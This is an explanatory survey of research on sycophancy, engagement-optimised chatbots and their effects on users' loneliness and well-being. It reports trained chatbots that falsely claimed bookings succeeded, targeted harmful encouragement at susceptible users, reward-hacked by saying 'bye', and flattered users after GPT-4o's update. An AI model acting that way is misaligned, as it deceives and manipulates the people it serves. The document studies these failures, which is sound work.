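Users' reactions can shape a chatbot even if nobody trains it on them, because companies use A/B tests to choose what to release. They give a new version to a random group of users, compare that group with users of the old version, and release the new one if measures such as return visits improve. Suppose ten candidate versions give equally good advice but happen to flatter users to different degrees. If flattery brings people back, the version with the most return visits will probably be one of the most flattering.

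Any of these methods can produce sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval, especially with overly flattering or agreeable responses. A sycophantic chatbot may also confirm a false belief or encourage an angry user to act on impulse. Agreement alone isn't sycophancy, since a tutor should tell a student that a correct sentence is correct.

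### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Suppose a chatbot can give only two answers to a question, an agreeable one, *a*, and a frank one, *b*, and a share p of annotators prefer *a*. In the standard model of such choices, the reward model scores *a* higher than *b* by ln(p/(1−p)). Training then looks for the chatbot with the highest expected score, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting chatbot. If π₀ gives the starting chatbot's probabilities and β is the weight of the penalty, the best-scoring chatbot π satisfies

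$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the chatbot starts by giving each answer half the time, and 60% of annotators prefer the agreeable one. With β = 1, it learns to give the agreeable answer 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, it learns to do so 98% of the time, so a modest majority among annotators produces almost uniform behaviour. The same arithmetic favours frankness if 60% of annotators prefer the frank answer.

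*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the growth of sycophancy from comparison data, through a biased reward, to the trained model's behaviour. It proposes changing the training to prevent any increase in agreement with the user's stated view, while keeping the model as close as possible to what ordinary training would produce.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) is more pessimistic. It cites an earlier experiment in which annotators preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones at significant rates. It argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because a choice between two answers cannot capture everything that makes one better. More data of the same kind would indeed leave p unchanged, but better-informed annotators or clearer guidelines could change it. Anthropic reports that sycophantic behaviour has declined across its model generations but has not disappeared.

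### A simulation with a few susceptible users

Some of the early evidence on training with users' own feedback came from simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from other language models playing the users. In each round, the chatbot talked with these users, and training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

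In one setting, users wanted a chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings to replies that mentioned the error, and the chatbot learned to report a successful booking or talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about desires such as taking drugs or stealing. They gave it good ratings if it supported those desires, and it learned to encourage them.

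That result is unsurprising if every user rewards harmful encouragement, so the researchers also tested a mix of users in the therapy setting. Most were independent and rated harmful encouragement badly, but as few as 2% were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and rated such encouragement highly. The chatbot learned to identify these susceptible users from details of their background. It gave them harmful encouragement while giving the others appropriate advice.

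Training on user approval would favour a chatbot that gives harmful encouragement only to the users who like it. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 users like such encouragement and 980 dislike it. A chatbot that encourages nobody pleases 980 users, one that encourages everybody pleases 20, and one that encourages only the 20 pleases all 1,000. Compared with encouraging nobody, targeting the 20 raises average approval by two percentage points, which a company could easily mistake for a small improvement in quality.

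The safeguards worked poorly. In the therapy setting, harmful behaviour fell little even when safety examples made up to 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped reporting false bookings and instead discouraged users from booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, probably because they didn't contain the cues that triggered the behaviour.

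No real people took part, and the researchers wrote the susceptible users' reactions into the simulation. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn in training to identify such users if they exist and reveal their susceptibility in conversation, but not how common they are. The models were also much weaker than those of 2026, though Williams and colleagues found similar effects in a model more than three times as large.

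### Training on hearts from real users

Meta then tried this kind of training on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart reactions people can leave on replies from the company's chatbot, Meta AI. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, and added its score to scores for helpfulness and safety. They then gave three versions of the chatbot to randomly chosen users, with at least a million prompts per version.

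| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot said "bye" more often because people tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation. In the training data, replies containing the word were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had typed gibberish or "ok". Per million replies, that version received about 280 more hearts than the version without this training and said "bye" about 20,800 more times.

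Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning the chatbot exploits a surface feature that goes with approval. They had chosen hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. But both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, whereas a chatbot trained to keep people talking would be expected to ask more. Training for approval and training for engagement can therefore change a chatbot's behavior in different ways.

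The training also made the chatbot more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Perhaps people in those conversations wanted warmth and got it. The fall in the helpfulness score doesn't show whether they did, because the score predicts what annotators would prefer. It shows only that annotators and users valued different things. The published analysis groups users by topic, not susceptibility, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot treated vulnerable people differently, as happened in the simulation.

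### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within days, users were sharing examples of the chatbot's absurd flattery. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI began returning users to an earlier version on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including changes to memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, the company said the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift.

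OpenAI's pre-release checks also failed to stop the update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good but included no specific test for sycophancy. Users in small A/B tests seemed to like the new model, though some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reactions over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

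*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions of ChatGPT, and one they called HH stood out in A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH did too much to keep conversations going and to validate users.

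Sycophancy therefore increased both users' approval and their return visits. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. As with clickbait, measuring satisfaction over a longer period helps only if users eventually tire of the flattery.

The average user may in fact have preferred HH. The complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, who may not have been typical. OpenAI based its case against the update partly on its written standards for the model, which discourage sycophancy. The company was therefore setting aside a measured preference because it considered that preference a poor guide to what was good for people.

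OpenAI went back to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also called too sycophantic. In August 2025, it released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users said they felt they had lost a friend. That October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some people were still trying to recreate GPT-4o months later.

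### CharacterFlywheel

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* paper (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of a chatbot deliberately optimised for engagement. The product lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. The paper describes 15 versions of the underlying model, all built from Llama 3.1. Meta developed the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight by April 2025.

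After each release, the team collected conversations, removed unsafe and private material, and picked a varied sample. Annotators compared possible replies by how engaging they were. The team trained a reward model on their choices and used its scores to train the next version, which it then tested on users. The training therefore already optimized for engagement, although the ratings came from paid annotators.

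For each A/B test, the team typically gave the new version to 10% of traffic and the current one to another 10%, and compared the two groups over seven days. It used two main measures. Engagement breadth is the average share of the test's periods in which a person used the product. Engagement depth is the average amount of use among people who used it at all:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar{Y}_i \qquad\qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

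Here Ȳᵢ is the share of periods in which person i was active, Sᵢ is that person's total use, and Aᵢ is 1 if they used the product during the test and 0 if they didn't.

Seven of the eight releases increased both measures, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. If each period was a day and the average person had been active on two days of the week, an 8.8% gain would raise that to about 2.18 days. Depth ignores inactive people, so it can rise just because light users leave. Such departures are unlikely to explain the best results, because breadth rose too. Version 11, for example, increased breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%.

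The team also measured the effect of training on fresh conversations. It trained the same model twice, once on prompts from the latest version's users and once on prompts from users of earlier versions. Fresh prompts led to 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. The engineers purposely strengthened a reflexive feedback loop, in which each version influences what users write, and what they write works best for training the next version.

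Conversations can also reinforce a chatbot's habits when the reward does not favour them. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so the reward could not favour replies with emojis. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the chatbot imitated the earlier turns of the conversations.

#### Why version 12 failed

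Version 12 changed breadth by only 0.05% and reduced depth by 2.9%, although the reward model had predicted a large improvement. On users' conversations, the reward model scored the new version's replies above the old version's in 70.7% of comparisons, whereas successful versions usually won between 50% and 65%. On conversations from internal testing, the new version won only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scored highly but couldn't score reliably. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

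The team had also trained models to predict users' own reactions, such as whether they would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. It concluded that these predictions were unsuitable for direct optimisation. People often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a useful clarifying question that came before it, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. People also gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, which encouraged flattery.

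Approval was much more common for some uses than for others, so a model could predict it by detecting a romantic role-play instead of evaluating the reply. The predictions also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. The team kept the two most reliable predictions but used them only to help rank candidate replies when choosing training examples.

These precautions make the reward a more accurate measure of engagement, but they don't test whether engagement reflects users' welfare. If a lonely user kept chatting because the character discouraged them from seeing friends, all the predictions could still be accurate and all the A/B tests could still succeed.

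#### What the team measured

Besides use, Nie and colleagues measured the quality of replies, safety violations and general abilities. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Unnecessary refusals on users' prompts fell from over 20% to under 5%, and preachy replies also became less common. Some general abilities declined. For example, version 7 scored 50.5% on a difficult mathematics test, compared with 68% for the Llama model.

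Some of these changes probably made the product better for users. Someone who creates a patient language tutor presumably wants it to stay patient. The researchers list well-being among the product's purposes, but they report only on the chatbot's replies and people's use of it, not on users' loneliness, mood, sleep, regret or time with other people. A seven-day test would also miss effects that take months to appear.

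### Claude conversations that may disempower users

Researchers can also look for harm in ordinary conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The paper defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic, or their actions don't fit their values. A conversation is disempowering if it moves the person further in any of these directions.

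Values here are the deeper principles that guide a person across situations, not passing preferences. Losing a skill isn't enough to count, because someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because they use GPS can still act on their values. Relying on an expert isn't enough either.

A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the study mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that make disempowerment more likely. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe". For example, the potential for distorting the user's view of reality was severe if a user with common symptoms feared a rare disease and Claude told them, without caveats, that they had it. In a check, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings. The system also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as regret or actions based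 on false beliefs.

| Kind of potential | Typical pattern | Severe potential | Signs that it had occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted reality | Claude confirms unfounded beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user sends messages or follows plans that Claude wrote | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

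The last column also covers conversations with moderate potential, so its rates can be higher than those for severe potential. The rates in that column are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

Moderate or severe potential for reality distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software. The most common form was sycophantic validation, and Claude rarely invented false information. Typically, a user asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built further claims on the answer. In most of these cases, the potential distortion grew as the conversation went on.

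#### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues then analysed over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds. This held across subjects, so it isn't just because people rate personal conversations more generously.

Among people who showed signs of actual harm, those who seemed to have acted against their values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't their own gave below-average ratings. This is partly true by definition, since regret was one of the signs. People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. User approval may therefore eventually reflect someone's regret about a message they sent, but it is much less likely to reflect the harm of a delusion they still hold.

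The ratings have other limits. Few people rate conversations, and those who do may not be typical. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Conversations with disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated data over the year, but the researchers could not tell whether the cause was a change in Claude, in its users or in which conversations they chose to rate.

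Training directly on these ratings would risk encouraging such conversations. Anthropic trains a preference model (its term for a reward model built from comparisons) to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. To test one, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. They generated 32 replies to each and had the preference model pick the best from samples of increasing size, since a larger sample gives the model more influence over the result.

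The share of disempowering replies didn't change substantially as the samples grew. The preference model was therefore less biased toward such replies than users' ratings would suggest, but it didn't protect users from them either. If it had consistently preferred replies that left the judgement to the user, the share would have fallen. The test used artificial conversations, and the model that classified the replies sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference.

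#### People may want to defer

The high ratings might show that people enjoy agreement at the expense of their long-term interests. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that people may have a robust desire to defer, which would explain the ratings differently. In these conversations, users actively asked Claude what to do, whether they were wrong and what to write, and usually accepted the answer with little resistance.

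Some of this deference could be reasonable. A man who can't bring himself to write to his estranged brother may be grateful for a finished letter. If the letter expresses what he means, Claude has helped him act on his values, though the classifier might still flag the conversation. On the view that benefit is what users endorse on reflection, his thumbs-up would be good evidence that the letter helped him if he still felt the same after his brother replied.

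However, deferring to a chatbot isn't always good for users, even when they want to do it. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude wrote, saying "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. The thumbs-up data combine people like them with people like the grateful brother, and we can't tell from the ratings alone how many there are of each.

### Helping users or only pleasing them

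A company could learn more by training two versions of a chatbot, identical except that only one learns from users' reactions, and randomly assigning people to them. Higher ratings for the version trained on reactions would show little, because it learned to raise them. The company should instead compare results that a pleasant tone can't change, such as whether the woman learning Portuguese understands an unfamiliar speaker or whether a traveller's booking exists. Better results on these would mean that users' approval had taught the chatbot something useful, but if only its ratings were higher, it would mostly have learned to please.

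Personal advice has fewer objective results, so researchers would have to ask people again weeks later, when they know how things turned out. They would also need to check important factual beliefs independently, because people can be satisfied while believing something false. Finally, they would need to analyze results for vulnerable users separately, since serious harm to 2% of people could go unnoticed in an average.

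To test whether people want to defer to a chatbot, it could sometimes write the whole message and sometimes help the user work out what to say. People who had tried both could then choose between them for their next difficult message. If most still chose the finished message, and few regretted sending it, the high ratings would be much stronger evidence of a considered preference.

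## What repeated chatbot use does to wants and well-being

The widower with the companion chatbot looks forward to his evening chat all day, but we can't tell from that how much he enjoys it. Psychologists distinguish wanting, the drive to seek an experience, from liking, the pleasure taken in it. The two usually rise and fall together. When they don't, people can keep returning to something they enjoy less and less, and a company that counts return visits may see their visits increase and wrongly conclude that they are benefiting more.

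### How wanting and liking come apart

The distinction between wanting and liking comes from research on the brain chemical dopamine, which Robinson and Berridge (2024) review in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes, so researchers can measure liking by watching their faces. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant brain regions never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still licked their lips when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly, but they didn't seem to like it more.

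Robinson and Berridge use these results to explain addiction. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system react more strongly to reminders of the drug, so wanting grows even if liking stays the same or declines. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for saline and another for a dose of cocaine too low to feel. They said that both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more often. Most people who try drugs don't become addicted, and even with heroin, only 25–40% do.

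*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. People formed meaningful bonds with them, but the studies did not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

A smaller gap between wanting a chatbot and liking it would still be a warning sign, though not proof of harm. Someone who has run every morning for ten years may enjoy it less than at first and miss it more when injured, but running is still good for them. The worrying pattern is one in which people want the chatbot more, like it less and get no other benefit from it.

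### Five levels of friendliness

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for all three parts. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B that differed in relationship-seeking, which included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of investment in the user. The versions ranged from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the ordinary model) to +1 (the most relationship-seeking). To make them, the researchers added or subtracted different amounts of a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that strengthens or weakens a trait when applied to a model's internal activity.

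They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later. They also randomised whether people discussed personal and emotional topics or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most results.

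The table compares the warm versions (above 0) with the cold ones (below 0) in the four-week trial.

| Measure, from 0 to 100 | Warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The difference shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | The difference stayed about the same |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, and faster with warmer versions |
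| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, and faster with warmer versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |

The warm chatbots lost much of their appeal as people tired of them and grew to like the cold ones. A company that collected ratings only from first conversations would overestimate the warm versions' lasting advantage almost threefold. The training methods in the previous section mostly use ratings of single replies, so they could favour warmth that users soon stop enjoying.

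Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth level of about +0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. Relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median 2025 model was equivalent to about +0.3, so commercial chatbots were moving towards the level with the greatest appeal.

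At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. People were about twice as likely to do so after the four-week trial as after the single-conversation trial, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to one trial or the other. Warmth increased people's intentions to seek AI companionship only in the four-week trial.

The warm versions improved people's mood slightly more right after a conversation, but this benefit faded over the month. The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health (a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection). For emotional health, the estimated difference was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a large average effect in either direction is unlikely.

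People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. The emotional-topics group was no worse off than people who had only one conversation, while the politics group was better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have replaced something more useful without doing direct harm. This explanation is uncertain because it relies on comparing the two trials.

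#### Did wanting really separate from liking?

Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly by how sad people felt when conversations ended. By this measure, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more over the month while liking it less. This figure doesn't by itself show that a distinct group of people was becoming dependent. About 68% of all participants wanted the chatbot more and about 41% liked it less, so around 28% would have shown both changes if the two were unrelated.

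The randomised comparison is better evidence. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and about one more for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional.

Sadness at an ending is also an imperfect measure of wanting. It rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, and the woman learning Portuguese might be equally sad at the end of a good course. Intentions to seek AI companionship are a closer measure, but people don't always do what they intend. The trial is therefore an early sign that warmth can increase demand without improving health, but it doesn't show addiction.

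### Two weeks without AI

Kirk and colleagues mainly compared chatbots with each other, so their results can't show whether people would be better off without one. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Between May and July 2026, the researchers randomly assigned them to avoid AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 services. Most participants used AI for practical purposes, and only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection.

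Compared with the one-day group, people who gave up AI for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely. Two weeks after they could use it again, the difference was 0.16. They also met more people in person and felt more socially supported. Their mood, general well-being and working hours did not change detectably.

These people weren't using AI as a friend, so its practical help had probably displaced contact with other people. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of phoning their mother misses the rest of the conversation too. AI can also take up time that people would otherwise spend together. When participants described how their social lives had changed, 7.7% said they had turned to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, and 9.2% of answers mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. However, 42.3% noticed little or no change.

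Displacement could also reinforce itself. If someone stops asking colleagues small questions, the next question may feel more awkward, which makes the chatbot even more convenient. The benefit of stopping was greater for people who had been using ChatGPT longer, as this explanation would predict, but it didn't depend on how much they used it each day. Long-time users may also differ from newer ones in other ways.

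The result needs to be replicated. The researchers chose a sample size to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations or more, and this effect was a third of that size, which makes a chance result more plausible. Participants knew they were avoiding AI and may have expected to become more sociable. At the end, 86% of the two-week group answered the survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, so the remaining members of the two groups may no longer have been comparable. The study also excluded people who would not give up AI for $40 a week, and they may include those who benefit most from it.

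The lasting effect is harder to explain. At the follow-up, the two-week group said they were using AI less, but the records some of them shared showed no significant difference in ChatGPT use. Perhaps they had got back into the habit of asking other people for help.

### Talking to a chatbot every day

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) tested the effect of talking to AI more, rather than less, in a French trial reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* They asked a randomly chosen group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. The conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings and reduced life satisfaction, and people ate more dinners alone.

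Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that, in a sample of 12,365 participants, those who talked to AI rated the conversations as enjoyable. People can therefore like a chatbot that makes them lonelier, so a company could not rule out harm by checking that users still like the chatbot as much as they want to use it.

The trial supports the idea that AI displaces other people, but its results could have another explanation. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some AI conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination. Thinking about personal problems every day might have that effect even without a chatbot, which the trial could have tested by having a third group write a daily diary. Some participants also talked to AI only because the trial instructed them to, and people who seek out such conversations might respond differently.

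*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. On average, people became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so either change could have had an outside cause, such as the season.

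People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels on these measures. But the researchers did not randomise time spent, so a bad month could have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to the chatbot. Fang warned that more use does not necessarily cause harm, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*.

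With usage time held equal, people who used either voice were less lonely than those who typed. But the voices had also led people to spend more time with the chatbot, so adjusting for time can hide part of a voice's effect. In a companion analysis of over 3 million ChatGPT conversations, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues, so averages across all users may not describe those few users well.

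#### Companions and confession

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) focuses on users with closer relationships to chatbots. The researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, and 237 of them shared their chats. Only 11.8% said companionship was their main reason for using the service, but 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

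More intensive use was associated with higher well-being overall, but people who mainly wanted companionship had lower well-being than other users, especially if they confided in the chatbot. One standard deviation more self-disclosure was associated with a well-being score 0.30 lower among people seeking companionship and 0.08 higher among other users. People who confide in each other usually feel closer and have higher well-being. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, the researchers suspect that a chatbot can't provide these benefits because it has no personal information to share in return.

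The survey results are equally consistent with the opposite explanation, that people confided in chatbots because they were already unwell. Distress was a theme in 61% of the conversations with high self-disclosure, and suicidal thoughts were a theme in 18%. The pattern for self-disclosure also disappeared when the researchers identified companionship from how people described their chatbots instead of from their stated reason for using them.

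The paper's estimates don't suggest that intensive chatbot use was worse for people with small social networks than for others, although Stanford HAI's summary links intense use in this group to poor well-being. People with small networks had lower well-being in general, but among them, those whose use was one standard deviation more intense scored about 0.36 higher on well-being. Among people with large networks, the difference was about 0.14. People who sought companionship from chatbots had lower well-being, by about the same amount whatever the size of their network.

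Following people over time has not settled whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. More social use of chatbots predicted later loneliness when they measured it with a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later. These could both be true, in which case loneliness and chatbot use would form a feedback loop.

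### When chatbots help

Several experiments have found that talking to a chatbot relieves loneliness, at least briefly. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026) found that one conversation with an AI companion helped about as much as talking to another person. The conversations lasted 15 minutes, according to Knowledge at Wharton. An empathetic and friendly chatbot reduced loneliness most, a helpful but unempathetic one reduced it a little, and a deliberately useless one had no effect. The benefit appeared again when people talked to the friendly chatbot every day for a week.

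Some benefits have lasted longer. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study in which severely lonely Chinese college students who used the companion app Replika were less lonely after one, three and five months. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a six-week study in which students with a wellness chatbot had better emotional and general well-being than students without one. Zhang and colleagues also note that chatbots designed for psychological support can help people, but ordinary companion chatbots may not.

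A two-week trial with new university students found that a chatbot can improve mood without relieving loneliness. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that students who texted another student every day became about 9% less lonely, while those who texted a chatbot became about 2% less lonely, the same as students who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot did reduce negative mood more than the journal, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), and it expressed more empathy than the human partners. After the study, students were more likely to keep texting a person than a chatbot.

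Ruo-Ning Li, the trial's lead author, thinks the chatbot fell short because its users had no chance to give something back. But the students who texted each other had also met briefly in person, which may have helped. The trial is evidence that texting a person is better than texting a chatbot when a willing partner is available. It is weaker evidence about the widower if he would otherwise spend the evening alone.

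#### Users who feel more capable

In 2025, Beacock, Xu and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026). They used diaries, interviews and observation at home and at work. Participants most often said that AI had made them more able to shape their own lives.

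The researchers sorted these gains into five kinds: completing tasks, thinking clearly, managing emotions, dealing with other people and handling institutions. Koh, a father in Singapore, used AI to learn what to ask the clinicians treating his autistic son and no longer felt out of control. Charmaine credited AI with better communication at work and higher pay. Valerie said it saved her enough time for two-hour lunches with colleagues, so by her account it made room for social contact rather than displacing it.

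The people reporting these perceived gains had already made AI part of their daily lives, and people who tried it and gave up might report different experiences. Nobody can know whether Charmaine would have got the raise anyway. Participants also tended to forgive serious failures. Ten hours before an investor meeting, Rhonda's chatbot failed to produce the presentation it had promised, but she kept using it because she felt it had helped her so much in other ways, including in leaving a religious cult. Continued use may therefore reflect a considered judgement of the whole relationship, though that judgement could be wrong.

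Many participants had doubts of their own. Travis was relieved to have help with data analysis, but he caught himself wanting to ask AI for a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb". The people with the least stable lives reported the largest gains. They also used AI for more sensitive matters, so they could be hurt most if the chatbot misled them.

In the deactivation experiment, however, people who had given up AI for fourteen days felt more competent and autonomous than the one-day group two weeks after they could use it again, by 0.18 standard deviations on each measure. Competence and autonomy are close to the agency that Beacock and colleagues' participants thought AI had given them. Both findings could be right if AI helps people achieve more while making them less sure what they can do alone. But the differences had not appeared at the end of the fourteen days, and participants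 may simply have been proud of managing without AI.

### Who benefits, and compared with what

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from what they compared chatbots with and when they measured the effects. Chatbots do well compared with a useless bot or an ordinary evening alone, especially when people report how they feel right afterwards. They do worse compared with human contact, or after a month of use has had time to change people's routines. A lonely person can therefore feel better after every conversation but be lonelier by the end of the month, if the conversations replace enough time with friends.

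The average effects are mostly small. A drop in loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations is similar in size to the effects of leaving Facebook or Instagram. Few studies have lasted longer than a month or two, and the year-long survey could not establish cause and effect. Most of the evidence on companion apps comes from people who had already chosen to use them.

Findings from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 also may not hold for the chatbots of late 2026, which are far more capable and may give better advice, form stronger bonds or displace more human help. Zhao and colleagues studied people who were using ChatGPT in mid-2026, so their findings are the most current. Kirk and colleagues kept each chatbot's warmth fixed, so they tested how a chatbot changes its users but not what happens when a company retrains it on the changed users' reactions.

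A trial could settle whom chatbots help by recruiting isolated people and people with plenty of company separately, then randomly assigning members of each population to spend six months using a warm chatbot, using an equally capable but businesslike one, keeping a daily diary or texting another person. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between any two of these eight groups would take roughly 1,570 people per group, or about 12,600 in all, close to the size of the French trial.

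Researchers would ask people how much they enjoyed each conversation, and measure how much they wanted the next one by what they gave up to have it. They would also track loneliness and time spent with others, and give participants practical tasks to complete alone. If the warm chatbot left isolated people less lonely than the diary did without reducing their contact with others, it would be worth offering to people like the widower. If those people gave up more and more for conversations they enjoyed less, and were no less lonely after six months, the chatbot would be sustaining a demand it had helped to create.

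## How to test whether influence serves the user

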